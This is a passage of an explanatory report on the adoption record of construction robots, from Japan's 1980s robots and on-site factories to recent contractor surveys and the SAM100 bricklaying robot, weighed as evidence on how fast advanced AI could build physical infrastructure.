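# Construction robots: their adoption record and what it says about how fast AI could build physical infrastructure

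## What do construction robots do, and why compare them with AI forecasts?

A construction robot is a machine that does or measures building work on site with some autonomy. Different robots lay bricks, finish drywall (the plasterboard that lines interior walls), tie steel reinforcing bars together, mark floors, or record what crews have built. The term excludes robots that assemble wall panels in a factory. At a 2024 panel, Ivan Mutis, who teaches civil engineering at the Illinois Institute of Technology, said research had gone on for 40 or 50 years and called the results so far poor compared with those of other industries. *Four Failures Stunting the Adoption of Construction Robotics* reports his remarks. It was published by BuiltWorlds, a firm that surveys contractors about new technology.

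Construction robots also matter outside the building trade because, in some forecasts of advanced AI, machines build factories, power plants and data centres very quickly. Knowing how a building site works helps in judging how far the evidence from construction robots applies to these forecasts.

### One wall, from drawing to paint

An outside wall of a new American house may have brick on the outside and drywall on the inside. An architect draws the wall, and an engineer sizes the parts that carry load. On larger projects, the drawings often come from a building information model (BIM), a detailed 3D digital model that records each wall's position, thickness, materials and openings. Many construction robots take their instructions from this model. If there is no model, or the site no longer matches it, someone has to fix that before the robot can start.

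The owner hires a general contractor, the firm that runs the project. Its manager prices the work, sets the timetable, and picks and coordinates the subcontractors, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Construction Managers*. Subcontractors are the specialist firms for each trade, and in housing they do most of the work. *Average New Home Uses 24 Different Subcontractors* (Emrath, 2020) reports a survey of 354 American home builders, who on average subcontracted 84 percent of their construction costs. Nearly all of them always subcontracted the plumbing and wiring. Firms that start at least 100 homes a year subcontracted even more of the work, 92 percent.

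A crew digs a trench for the footing, lays rebar (steel bars that strengthen concrete) in it, and ties the bars with wire where they cross. Work then stops for an inspection. In Maryland, St. Mary's County's *Residential Inspections* (2023) requires an inspector to check the depth, width, soil and steel before anyone pours concrete. Once the foundation is built, a worker marks where the walls, pipes and fixings will go. This job is called layout, and a mistake in it affects every trade that follows.

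Carpenters frame the walls and roofers close the house in. Electricians and plumbers run wires and pipes through the open frame, and an inspector has to see their work before anybody covers it. The framing inspection can happen only after those systems pass. In St. Mary's County, the metal connectors that tie the structure down must also be inspected before brick hides them, unless they are on the inside. Then a mason cuts bricks to size, mixes and spreads mortar, sets each brick, checks the wall with a level and a plumb line, and clears off the extra mortar before it hardens. Most of this happens outdoors, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Masonry Workers*, bad weather can upset the schedule.

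Inside, workers put insulation into the frame, which Rowan County, North Carolina, also inspects before any wall covering goes on. Drywall installers hang the boards, and tapers cover the joints and prepare the surface for paint. If a wall has to resist fire, for example because it divides two homes, the inspector comes back after the boards are hung and before they are taped. After painting, the house gets a final inspection, and then the family can move in.

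All of these stops are mandatory. Under the International Residential Code, the model code for houses that American cities and counties adopt as local law, no work may go past an inspection point until the building official approves it. The City of Kingsville's *Inspections required* (2021), a Texas handout for builders, reproduces this rule. So a drywall crew or robot that arrives the day before the electrical inspection can't cover that wall. A machine that halves the time for one step doesn't shorten the waits between steps unless somebody also rearranges the schedule.

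### Why a site is not a factory

In a car plant, the product moves between fixed workstations. *What Kind of Production is Construction?* (Ballard and Howell, 1998) groups construction with shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing as fixed position manufacturing, in which the product grows too large to move, so crews move through it, adding pieces as they go. Unlike a ship, a building is also fixed to the ground, and soil, wind, earthquake risk, building codes and the strictness of the officials who apply them differ from one plot to the next.

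Other industries share some of these traits. Farming happens on site, and film crews are temporary teams. Ballard and Howell thought that only construction combines them all. Its crews assemble a large object from parts in the place where it will stay, usually to a unique design, and the firms involved may never work together again.

A welding arm in a car plant stays bolted to one spot, and the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times. A construction robot has to get to the work, perhaps up a staircase, and figure out where it is. Another trade may have stacked boards in its path overnight or left a hole in the floor. Timber bows, and a finished wall can stand a centimetre from where the drawing puts it. Only parts of a building site offer the conditions in which, according to BuiltWorlds' *Construction's Roadblocks to Robotics*, construction robots do best: repetitive tasks,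 controlled surroundings and uninterrupted work.

The trades also wait for one another, some more than others. Ballard and Howell give the example of concrete work, which runs from excavation to formwork (the mould for the concrete), rebar, pouring and curing. The rebar crew has almost no choice about what to do next, because the crew before it determines that. Electricians who follow pipefitters through an industrial plant have more freedom, because they can start in any finished area. A robot in the concrete sequence sits idle whenever the crew ahead of it is late.

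One response is to move work from the site to a factory. Ballard and Howell favoured this wherever it made sense, but thought some work would always have to stay on site. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* reports that prefabrication supplied about a third of new American homes at its 1960–1970 peak and now supplies about 5 percent.

### The four kinds of robot

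Bricklaying robots use an arm or boom to pick up bricks or blocks, apply mortar or adhesive, and set them along a path that software computes from the digital model. People still load the machine and usually finish the joints.

Drywall-finishing robots coat the joints with filler and sand them smooth after installers have hung the boards. The job is dusty, repetitive and hard on the shoulders.

Rebar-tying robots travel over flat mats of steel bars, like those used in bridge decks, find the crossings with cameras, and twist wire around them.

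Survey and layout robots record and mark the site. A layout robot, such as Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter, drives across a bare floor and prints the plan on it at full size. Survey robots, some of them on legs, carry cameras or laser scanners around the site to make an as-built scan, a 3D or photographic record of what crews have built, which engineers compare with the plan. Both kinds have a much easier job than robots that build, because they add nothing to the building except ink.

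There are others (robots that drill ceilings, robots that demolish, driverless earthmovers), but these four have the longest or the most instructive histories.

### Four stages of adoption

"In use on construction sites" can mean nearly anything, so it's worth fixing four terms.

In a demonstration, the robot works on a test wall or a staged job, and no contractor depends on the result. In a pilot, a contractor tries the robot on one or a few projects without committing to use it again. Repeat use begins when a contractor brings the robot back on later projects because it is worth the money. The robot is standard practice when the firm normally uses it for the task and would need a reason to do the work by hand.

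A demonstration shows that the machine can do the task, at least under favorable conditions, and a pilot shows that a contractor was interested enough to try it. The step from pilot to repeat use is the most informative, because by then the contractor has seen the setup time, breakdowns and cost, and still chooses to use the machine again. Many machines never get that far. George Perrett, who has three decades of experience in scaffolding and now works for the manufacturer PERI, told the 2024 panel about technology firms that ran pilots on his company's industrial projects, left, and were never heard from again.

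Each stage describes one firm's use of robots for one task, so layout robots can be routine for one contractor while another has never used one. The stages also help clarify company announcements, in which "fifty projects" might mean fifty pilots with fifty customers or repeat use by one customer. Surveys of contractors now use similar categories. In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), the answers range from exploring robots to having them as a standard part of operations, and no respondent said robots were standard.

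### Construction productivity since 1970

These robots entered an industry whose labor productivity has declined. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculated in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that real value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. It had grown faster than in the economy as a whole through the 1950s and well into the 1960s. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

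The measured decline in construction productivity depends heavily on the price adjustment. To measure real output, economists divide what the industry earns by an index of construction prices. After 1970 that index rose 5.47 percent a year, against 3.37 percent for prices generally, a gap that nearly triples the relative price of construction over fifty years. If the index runs too high, for example because it misses improvements in quality, then real output looks too low and productivity seems to fall when it didn't. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, the decline disappeared and construction productivity nearly kept pace with the economy's.

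They didn't take this as proof that the construction index was wrong, but they looked for a measure that needed no prices, such as homes per worker. In single-family building, this fell from 2.63 a year in the early 1990s to 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses also got bigger, so they counted square feet as well. That gave their most favourable result, with single-family builders improving by about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy.

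Newer studies mostly find that construction productivity has fallen, but their estimates of the decline differ. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, estimated that it fell by more than 30 percent from 1970 to 2020. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that fixing the measurement problems would reduce the average annual decline for 1990 to 2024 from 1.0 percent to 0.3 percent. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, found that productivity growth was weak even under generous assumptions about unrecorded quality. It seems safe to say that construction productivity has not improved the way it has in other industries, but it is less clear whether it has got much worse.

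Industrial building, which includes factories and is relevant to AI forecasts, is the one recent exception. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) shows productivity in this category rising 45.7 percent in 2023 and another 16.0 percent in 2024. In 2023, output rose 49.5 percent while hours rose 2.6 percent, but the hours leave out subcontractors. The Bureau warns that counting them typically lowers estimates of productivity growth, often by a lot. Some of the jump may well come from general contractors handing work to other firms, rather than from crews building faster.

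A lack of equipment doesn't explain the long stagnation well, because Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction's capital stock per worker grew slightly faster than the economy's. The nature of the work doesn't seem to rule out progress either. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) traced homes per worker back to 1900 and found a boom between 1940 and 1970, after which the figure plunged. They blame local land-use rules that keep projects small, which keeps firms small and leaves them little reason to invest in new methods. Their evidence on the cause is partly a model and partly correlation, so it isn't conclusive. The boom itself is harder to dismiss, and it means builders have made large gains before on real sites exposed to the weather.

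### What the comparison can test

Some forecasts assume that cheap machine intelligence will quickly lead to new industrial facilities. The boldest describe an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. Even with that intelligence, somebody has to design each factory, get permits, buy materials and equipment, build on the site, and connect the power. Construction robots provide long-running evidence about one of these steps, the work on site. Their record shows what happened after engineers had a machine that could do a building task, including how long contractors took to adopt it, if they ever did.

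The record of construction robots can be read as a warning that building may run into physical bottlenecks, which are limits that come from materials, machines, sites or rules rather than from a lack of intelligence. Examples include delays by the previous crew, waits for inspections and the time concrete takes to cure. A forecaster who uses construction robots as a reference class (the set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate for a new one) would then expect slow progress, even with very capable software.

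The other reading is that the record is weak evidence about advanced AI. Most of these robots were built for narrow tasks and coped badly with clutter and surprises, and handling surprises is roughly what better AI would improve. Their customers were mostly small firms trying to keep a single job within budget, whereas a company or government in a hurry for data centres might pay far more for speed. A capable AI might also direct human crews at first instead of using robots, or redesign the building so that machines could put it up easily.

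Both readings can be partly right, and which one fits a given robot depends on what stopped it. If a robot failed because it couldn't see or adapt, its failure is weak evidence against a future system that can. If it worked well but sat idle because it had to wait for other trades or cost more than the crew it replaced, intelligence was not the binding constraint (the limit that sets the pace, so that easing the others changes little).

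## How widely have construction robots been used?

The largest attempt to put robots on building sites took place in Japan between about 1980 and the early 2000s. Tetsuji Yoshida, who worked for Shimizu, one of Japan's big general contractors, dates the start of the research to 1982 in *Automation and Robotics in Construction. State of the Art in Japan*, written in the early 1990s. At first the engineers wanted to take people out of dangerous jobs. Then a building boom changed their aim. Construction investment rose from under 50 trillion yen in 1983 to about 70 trillion in 1989, and there weren't enough formwork carpenters, masons and rebar workers. Wages climbed and projects ran late. Makers of construction equipment showed little interest in robots in the early years, so the general contractors took the lead.

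American visitors, whose report is in the archives of NIST, the US standards agency, found that every Japanese contractor they visited had a research laboratory with more than 200 staff and a budget above $10 million. The visitors also thought the Japanese government could change building codes fairly easily to allow a new technique. So the first wave had richer sponsors, and perhaps more flexible rules, than most attempts since.

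### One robot for one job

Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, calls Shimizu's SSR-1 of 1983 the world's first construction robot. It sprayed fireproofing, the coating that keeps a steel frame from losing its strength in a fire. Contractors later built robots that smoothed concrete floors, welded columns, lifted ceiling panels, painted outside walls and inspected tiles. Engineers call these single-task construction robots because each did one job.

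Counts of construction robot types differ. *Construction Robots* (Cousineau and Miura, 1998) described over 100, and *Automated and Robotic Construction* (Linner, 2013) compared 140. *Application of Robots to the Construction Sites* (Miyaguchi, 2021) counted more than 160 in the Japanese industry between 1980 and 2000, including over 20 at Takenaka, the contractor where Miyaguchi works. These are all counts of designs, and a design may have been built only once and used for only a week.

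The best evidence on actual use is a 1996 paper by Warszawski and Navon, *Survey of Building Robots*. They found 81 building robots in conference papers, journals and company publications, and asked the developers what had become of each. The developers answered for 72 robots, 52 of them Japanese.

| Furthest stage reached | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | 4 | 6% |
| Laboratory prototype | 15 | 21% |
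| Tested on a real site | 22 | 31% |
| Used on site at least five times, and at least once a year | 21 | 29% |
| Sold commercially | 10 | 14% |

The fourth row is close to repeat use, and 31 of the 72 robots got at least that far. That is a better record than construction robots' reputation suggests, but by the time of the survey only 18 were still in use, a quarter of the total. Developers had abandoned 29 during development and another 16 after putting them to work. The real share still in use was probably lower, because some failed robots may never have been described in a journal, and the survey's answers came from people who had built the machines.

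Of the 18 machines still in use, 11 either moved materials and boards or finished concrete floors. Operators steered 12 of the 18 by remote control the whole time, and the other six followed programmed instructions for at least some of their work. If a machine needs some autonomy to count as a robot, fewer than ten of the 72 were robots still in use.

The number of machines at work was small too. Hasegawa's *Current Status and Key Issues for Construction Automation and Robotics in Japan* reported the results of a survey by the Japan Construction Mechanization Association, also in 1996. The most common machine was a wireless-controlled manipulator for positioning steel beams, with 460 at work, followed by mortar sprayers, with 265. Only 30 robots finished concrete floors, and 10 welded beams. The ten types of machine on Hasegawa's list total 1,133 units, even with road cutters and snow graders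 included. Japanese factories had about 400,000 robots at the time.

Miyaguchi describes less adoption than the 1996 figures do, reporting that almost all of the 160 types stayed at the trial stage and hardly any became widespread. This is partly because Miyaguchi wrote 25 years later, when contractors had had time to drop more of them. The difference may also depend partly on what counts as a robot. Excluding devices such as remote-controlled clamps would reduce Japan's modest success to almost nothing.

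### Why contractors stopped using them

For *Study on Development and Utilization of Construction Robots*, Kameda, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 85 developers at 16 companies in 1996, focusing on a dozen of the more successful robots. Although 62 percent were mostly satisfied with the robot they had made, 53 percent were unhappy with how much it was used. The most common reason they gave for this was that the robot brought too little economic benefit (27 percent), followed by its only being suited to large buildings (21 percent) and the time needed to prepare the site (15 percent).

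According to Miyaguchi, the robots took time to prepare partly because engineers tried to automate a whole series of steps that a skilled worker would do, which made the machines so big and heavy that they were hard to bring in and set up. Batteries and wireless links were poor, so the robots trailed cables for power and control. The software was also poor, and each machine needed its own operator.

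A robot could therefore do its task very quickly and still save little time over the day. Potter adds that many robots couldn't get into narrow spaces, and that safety rules kept other workers away while a robot was running, which delayed their work. When a robot did speed up its own task, the bottleneck often moved to another task.

The way the industry divides its work made this worse. Warszawski and Navon point out that the firm using the robot would usually be a subcontractor, but only the general contractor could arrange the smooth, clear floors, access between storeys and steady supply of materials that the robot needed. The general contractor had little reason to do this for another firm's machine. Warszawski and Navon estimate that a robot could replace three or four workers on suitable work, but had to spend at least 1,500 to 2,000 hours a year on site to compete with manual labour.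 That is roughly a full-time job, and few buildings offered enough suitable work.

Sharing the machines between firms might have solved this, but contractors were reluctant to use robots that their competitors had developed, and equipment leasing companies avoided them because they suited few jobs and needed specialist staff, according to *Problems and Effects of Automation and Robotization* (Obayashi, 1992). Shigeyuki Obayashi, a professor at the Science University of Tokyo, warned that the robots might remain little more than "a public relations tool". By Hasegawa's figures, each type cost 75 million yen to develop on average, and that cost was spread over very few units.

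Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main aim. In the survey that Hasegawa reported, it made up 5 percent of the stated purposes, compared with 18 percent for saving labour and 16 percent for safety. The companies put their success rate at 62 percent for safety, 50 percent for saving labour and 20 percent for saving money. A contractor might accept safer work without savings, but that isn't an obvious reason to buy a second robot.

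### Factories on top of towers

From the mid-1980s, the big contractors tried to adapt the site to the machines. They built on-site factories, which surround part of a building with cranes, hoists and robots and move as the building grows.

According to Potter, crews using Shimizu's version, called SMART, built the lowest floors in the ordinary way and then assembled a covered factory over the top of the building. Lifts brought up steel beams, precast concrete floor slabs and façade panels, each with a barcode for tracking. Hoists on rails carried each piece into place, a laser system checked its position, and robots welded the steel. Other crews finished the floors already framed below. Jacks then raised the factory one storey and the work began again. Shimizu first used SMART on a real building in 1991, for Juroku Bank.

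The fullest account of these systems is *Integrated Automated/Robotic On-site Factories*, a handbook by Thomas Bock and Thomas Linner of the Technical University of Munich. They found 30 systems worldwide, 24 for putting buildings up and six for taking them down, with about 60 uses in total, an average of two each. SMART and two systems from the contractor Obayashi Corporation, ABCS and Big Canopy, were used more often, six times each, and a later chapter gives as many as ten uses for SMART and ABCS. These systems were clearly reused, but only by companies that had spent heavily on developing them and wanted to learn from them.

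The contractors measured labour savings of 20 to 70 percent, depending on the task, according to Potter's summary. Taisei's T-Up system needed 70 percent fewer working hours than conventional construction, and Big Canopy put up a floor with a quarter of the labour of a more traditional precast method. Time savings were smaller. SMART shortened construction by about 15 percent. Obayashi Corporation claimed that ABCS saved two to three months on a 20-storey building and six months on a 40-storey one. A similar system called MCCS saved no time on an eight-storey building because it took so long to set up.

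These figures came largely from the companies that owned the systems, so they may be too high. But the systems may also have been capable of better results. Bock and Linner say that all of them were still experimental. Shimizu replaced half of its SMART workforce from one project to the next so that more people would learn the system, but this lost much of the skill each crew had built up. On some projects it ran only 10 of its 24 robotic trolleys.

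In their comparison, Big Canopy ran 10 percent faster when a person operated it by remote control than when it ran automatically. Another system, FACES, was also slower in automatic mode. So part of the shortfall came from control systems that couldn't yet match a human operator, and better software might have reduced it.

Still, the gains fell well short of what the contractors needed. Bock and Linner compared them with the roughly tenfold improvement that machines brought to car making and tunnelling. Cutting labour by 70 percent is a little over a threefold improvement, and the contractors achieved it only on some tasks. In *Conclusion*, the handbook's final chapter, Bock and Linner (2016) call the technology outstanding but say that its productivity and economic performance lagged behind comparable industries. Potter reports that Kajima, another contractor, calculated that its system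 would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years.

Potter thinks these building factories failed because feedback was too slow. Each trial could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take months or years, so engineers had few chances to find out what worked and improve it. In 2021, he could find none still in use. But Bock and Linner note that contractors often reused individual parts of the systems, including on the Tokyo Skytree, and that the approach was catching on in Japan for demolition.

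### Was this a failure or an early stage?

In 1996, Warszawski and Navon found that three quarters of the robots in their survey were out of use or still in development. Two years later, Cousineau and Miura thought the robots were already having a revolutionary impact on Japanese architecture, a view that now looks far too optimistic.

Bock and Linner make a more careful case for optimism in *Advanced Construction and Building Technology*. They use the S-curve, a standard model of how technologies develop. In the first phase, firms spend a lot and get little back. In the second, firms solve the technical and organisational problems and adoption grows quickly. In the third, the technology reaches its limits. Bock and Linner think construction robots have been in the first phase since the 1970s, so low adoption is expected and shouldn't count against them. They point out that cars became widely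 used only once there were roads.

In its first phase, a technology that never takes off looks the same as one that does. The S-curve describes technologies that succeeded, so it can't predict whether construction robots will. Bock and Linner inferred that growth was near from rising activity among companies, research institutes and governments, but Japan had plenty of such activity in 1990 and widespread adoption didn't follow.

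Japan is now trying again, with smaller ambitions. Bloomberg's *The Final Robotics Frontier* (2018) reported that a 30-storey office tower took about half a million man-days to build, and that this had hardly changed over the years. It also reported that at least a million construction workers would leave or retire within a decade. Shimizu responded with a new generation of robots that weld beams, haul supplies and install ceiling panels, much the same jobs robots did in the 1980s.

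Takenaka took a different lesson from the first wave. Its engineers now look for small chores that many trades share, such as moving carts, marking floors and sweeping up, and build a simple machine for one part of the chore. One machine sweeps up fireproofing that misses the beam, a job that used to take sprayers between a fifth and a quarter of the day. Miyaguchi reports that a worker's daily output rose from 80 to 125 square metres. Saving all of the sweeping time would raise output only to about 107, so something else must have helped too. Rental companies now stock Takenaka's transport robots, and Miyaguchi says the robots are busy but gives no numbers.

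The contractors have also become less secretive. Kajima, Takenaka and Shimizu now develop some robots together, and The Daily Engineering and Construction News of Japan (2021) reported that their consortium had grown to 16 companies and aimed to lower research costs and prices. This addresses the rivalry that Shigeyuki Obayashi complained about in 1992.

### What BuiltWorlds' surveys can and can't show

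The most quoted figures on contractors' current use of robots come from BuiltWorlds' annual survey, and they vary widely. BuiltWorlds' *Sentiment Around Construction Robotics Innovation Rises While Implementation Wavers* (2025) put the share of respondents who used some form of robotics or automated machinery at 65 percent in 2024 and 46 percent in 2025. BuiltWorlds (2026) gave 29 percent for 2025 and 79 percent for 2026. Construction changes too slowly for use to have moved that much in two years, so much of the variation must come from the survey.

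Differing definitions explain some of the discrepancy between the figures. Building Design+Construction (2024), a trade magazine, reported that the 2024 figure covered monitoring robots and service or labour robots, while 35 percent of contractors used autonomous heavy equipment. The 2025 figure combined robots and automated machinery. The BuiltWorlds (2026) questionnaire has separate categories for jobsite robotics and for autonomous and semi-autonomous machinery. The 29 percent may therefore be the 2025 result without the machinery, in which case it doesn't contradict the 46 percent.

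The 79 percent is harder to explain. In 2026, 32 percent of respondents had piloted a robot on at least one site, 19 percent used robots selectively, 16 percent used them regularly across projects, and none had made them standard, for a total of 67 percent. The other 12 points may be some of the 23 percent of firms that BuiltWorlds counts as only looking into robots, or the two totals may come from different groups of respondents.

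BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) describes use as up nearly 45 percent in a year. A rise from 46 to 67 percent would be an increase of about that size, while a rise from 29 to 79 percent would be an increase of about 170 percent. If 46 and 67 are the comparable figures, use fell from 65 percent to 46 and then returned to 67, so there was no boom.

The choice of starting point also determines whether repeat use grew, which matters more than the headline figure. BuiltWorlds reports that 12 percent of respondents were piloting robots in 2025. Subtracting that from 46 percent leaves 34 percent of firms past the pilot stage, almost the same as the 35 percent in 2026. Subtracting it from 29 percent leaves 17 percent, which would mean repeat use roughly doubled. Both readings fit what BuiltWorlds has published.

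The sample is also a problem. BuiltWorlds' *Annual Tools, Equipment, and Robotics Benchmarking Report* describes the programme as a way for member companies to compare their technology with that of their peers, and firms that join a network about construction technology are probably keener on it than most. BuiltWorlds doesn't give a sample size with these results, but the shares in its 2026 supplement all match whole numbers of firms out of 31: five firms would be 16 percent, six would be 19 percent and ten would be 32 percent. A larger sample could produce the same percentages. If there were only 31 firms, a single firm would shift each result by three points, and the 67 percent would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, even if the sample were random.

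Other publications cite these numbers anyway. *Equip Your 2025 Projects With the Right Construction Data and Stats*, a list of statistics for the trade from the software company Autodesk, repeats the 65 percent as the share of "construction firms" that use robots on site.

The breakdown by stage is the most reliable finding. Even in a group that probably leans towards early adopters, only about one firm in six used robots regularly, and layout and scanning were by far the most common uses. BuiltWorlds found that only about 3 percent of firms regularly used autonomous machinery, such as driverless earthmovers.

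### Singapore's count

Singapore has a government count of projects, which BuiltWorlds lacks. *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* (Ng, 2026) reported in July 2026 that, according to the Building and Construction Authority, more than 25 types of robot had worked on about 60 projects, up from virtually none in 2022. That is about 5 percent of the country's larger projects, which implies a total of roughly 1,200 larger projects.

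Singapore's motive for using robots is the same as Japan's in the 1980s. Nearly four in five of its 566,800 construction workers come from abroad, and contractors say these workers are getting harder to recruit. Painting robots are among the most common types. Edmund Ng, who runs a painting subcontractor, told the newspaper that one worker overseeing three robots now does work that used to take six people.

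Sixty projects in four years is quick for this industry, but the authority's figures don't separate a contractor's first trial from its fifth, so it is hard to say how much of this is repeat use. Public agencies have also pushed much of the growth, some by requiring robots in their tenders, so a contractor may take a robot to a second site more because the client wanted it than because the contractor found it worthwhile. Andy Lu of the Singapore Contractors Association said firms are curious but hesitate to spend 100,000 Singapore dollars on a robot that may not be proven.

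## Why have bricklaying robots not spread?

Bricklaying robots are better evidence on repeat use than Singapore's count, because two of them are well documented. The journalist Jonathan Waldman wrote a book about the makers of SAM100, an American machine. The Australian company behind Hadrian X is publicly listed, so it has to publish its accounts.

Bricklaying seems like the most obvious building trade to automate. A large wall takes tens of thousands of nearly identical bricks, all laid the same way, and the lifting wears out bricklayers' wrists, knees and backs. Inventors have been trying to mechanise the work for more than 120 years.

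### What a mason does

Bricks are small and made of fired clay, while blocks are larger and usually made of concrete. On American buildings, brick is mostly an outer layer called veneer, and blocks or a frame hold the building up.

The mason starts from the layout marks. Masonry Magazine's *Subject* points out that if the wall's length doesn't suit the size of the brick, the mason has to know what size to cut. Next the mason builds the corners, which the trade calls leads, and stretches a string between them to guide the bricks in the middle. Vegas Inc's *Bricklayers think they’re safe from robots. But are they?*, a report from a 2018 bricklaying contest, describes leads as one of the slowest parts of the job, and a mistake in one throws off the rest of the wall.

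Between the corners, the mason lays a bed of mortar, spreads more on the end of a brick, presses the brick down and taps it until it lines up with the string. Too much mortar pushes back against the brick, and too little leaves the bricks too close together. Every few rows, the mason adds metal ties to hold the veneer to the structure behind it. Above a window or door, the mason sets a lintel, a short beam that supports the bricks over the opening. Before the mortar hardens, someone must scrape off the excess, fill any holes and run a tool along every joint to make it smooth and slightly concave.

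Potter, who wrote the history of Japan's building factories, thinks mortar causes much of the difficulty for machines. It behaves partly like a liquid and partly like a solid, and its stiffness changes as people work it. Crews mix it on site, so every batch differs a little, and a machine that squeezes out the same amount each time will produce joints that vary.

Bricks also vary in size. Zak Podkaminer of Construction Robotics, which makes SAM100, said American bricks can be off by an eighth to three eighths of an inch in every dimension (Demaitre 2015, *Robotic bricklayers gear up for construction demand*). Three eighths of an inch is about the thickness of a normal mortar joint. Masons compensate by making some joints a little thicker and others thinner, without having to think much about it.

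Potter compares laying a brick with driving a nail. A nail gun gives much the same result with every shot, and a slightly crooked nail still holds. But a crooked brick spoils the row above it, so the mason keeps measuring and correcting. A machine has to do the same or have someone follow it who does. Power tools spread through the building trades without this ability because the worker holding the tool still decides where the nail or the cut goes.

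### Machines before SAM

The B1M's *A Short History of “Bricklaying Robots”* traces the idea to John Thomson, who patented a mechanical bricklayer in the United States in 1904, though at least one patent is a few years older. These machines ran along the wall, laying mortar and dropping bricks at fixed intervals, but they could not sense where the last brick had landed. The inventor John Knight apparently did build a wall with his machine, and it may still be standing.

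The Motor Mason of 1967 worked on much the same principle. It moved on rails beside the wall with a crew of three, a skilled bricklayer to check the quality and two labourers to feed it and move it into position. Its promoters claimed it worked five to ten times as fast as people did. It wasn't widely adopted, and The B1M guesses that it was cumbersome, broke down too often, or couldn't handle corners and windows.

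From the late 1980s, researchers tried robot arms with sensors and software that could in principle detect a brick and correct its position. The European ROCCO system is the best known. Few of these projects produced a prototype, and many avoided mortar by assuming walls built without it or with a more predictable glue. Pritschow, one of the researchers, wrote in 1996 that mortar was too difficult to handle. Potter found only one system of that generation that might have gone into production, the German Multistone 8000, which assembled wall panels in something close to a factory.

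### SAM100: from 150 bricks a day to 3,000

Construction Robotics, a small firm in Victor, New York, began work on SAM ("semi-automated mason") around 2007. Scott Peters, a former General Motors engineer, founded the firm with his father-in-law Nate Podkaminer, an architect. They decided that SAM would use ordinary bricks and mortar and the scaffolding that masons already had.

Cook's *Lay it again, SAM* describes how a crew sets up the robot. A forklift puts it on a track fixed to a mast climber, a work platform that moves up the wall. The masons set up a laser at one end of the wall and a target at the other, which together replace the masons' guide string. They load a map showing the position of every brick, take a few measurements and start the machine. A conveyor brings the bricks, and the arm picks each one up, coats it with mortar from a nozzle and sets it in the wall. The platform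 moves under the arm, and SAM has to correct for this within milliseconds, according to Masonry Magazine's *Masonry Technology* (2015).

SAM's first job, a factory wall near Rochester begun in October 2013, went badly, as Waldman recounts in *SAM*. The first brick took 50 seconds, and then the machine stuck because its rails had bent. It laid 108 bricks that day, and masons had to tap every one level and fill gaps in nearly all the joints. Raising the lasers to the next row took so long that the mortar in the hopper set. After ten days of laying, snow blocked the lasers and the job ended with 1,295 bricks in the wall. A local newspaper had reported that SAM could lay 3,000 bricks a day, but its best day was 150, well under half of what a mason lays.

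The machine got much faster. In 2015 a brick supplier in Frederick, Maryland, had SAM build a wall of its own warehouse without stopping, to prove that it could run all night. Jones (2015), in *Brick by brick, robot lays foundation for a new future in masonry*, reported that it laid over 4,000 bricks in 22 hours and 48 minutes, with three crews of masons working shifts beside it. That is about 175 an hour, three quarters of the 230 that Cook gives as its speed. The supplier's president, Alan Richardson, was pleased but said the robot needed "to be a little faster". ForConstructionPros reported that by 2017 Construction Robotics had a new version that could lay 350 bricks an hour.

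Contractors did see speeds close to that on suitable walls. Pepper Construction, the general contractor for a laboratory at Purdue University, reported that SAM laid 2,600 to 2,700 bricks a day with two masons and a labourer, on work that would otherwise have needed six to eight masons. Hoar Construction used SAM to replace the brick exterior of the 14-storey Poff Federal Building in Roanoke, Virginia. A Hoar manager told Construction Dive that SAM laid 250,000 bricks there, 70 percent of the total, at an average of 3,000 a day. Hoar had studied the drawings beforehand, and the walls were long and flat, without individual windows cut into them.

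The 2018 University Arts Building in Reno, Nevada, is probably a more typical case. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *University Arts Building construction first in Nevada to use bricklaying robot*, SAM placed a brick about every eight seconds, which would be 450 an hour if it never paused. It laid 200 to 250 an hour, so it seems to have spent about half its time waiting. SAM laid a little over 60,000 of the building's roughly 100,000 bricks. Masons laid the rest by hand, because SAM couldn't do corners, the edges of windows and doors, or the first five feet of any stretch of wall.

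| Job | Bricks SAM laid | Bricks a day | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory near Rochester, 2013 | 1,295 | 150 at best | Waldman |
| Warehouse in Frederick, 2015 | over 4,000 | about 1,400 at its average pace | Brick supplier |
| Arts building in Reno, 2018 | over 60,000 | 1,600 to 2,000 at its hourly rate | University and contractors |
| Purdue University laboratory | not given | 2,600 to 2,700 | General contractor |
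| Federal building in Roanoke | 250,000 | 3,000 on average | General contractor |
| Record, by 2017 | | 3,270 | Construction Robotics |

(For Frederick and Reno, the daily numbers assume eight hours of work.)

Commercial Observer's *Construction Robots Are Coming Online* reported that SAM laid nearly 375,000 bricks in three months at Shenandoah University in Virginia. This well-known figure must include bricks that people laid, unless the crew ran long shifts or had a second machine. Even with no days off, SAM would have had to lay over 4,000 bricks a day, well above the record of 3,270 that Construction Robotics claimed for an eight-hour shift on the same site. Hoar's manager also called the Roanoke job, which had 250,000 bricks and seems to have come later, SAM's largest to date.

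Claims that SAM was five or six times as fast as a mason also depend on the figure used for a mason's daily output. The Reno contractors put the average at 250 bricks, Pepper at 350 to 400, and Commercial Observer at 500 to 600. The claims also compare one robot with one person, although the robot needed several people. In Reno a crew of five worked with SAM, so 1,600 to 2,000 bricks a day comes to 320 to 400 per person. That is 30 to 60 percent more than the contractors' figure of 250, which is well short of fivefold. The gain is larger if the 250 leaves out the labourers who bring masons their materials. The contractors said the brickwork took two to three months instead of four to five.

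### Five sales and a change of product

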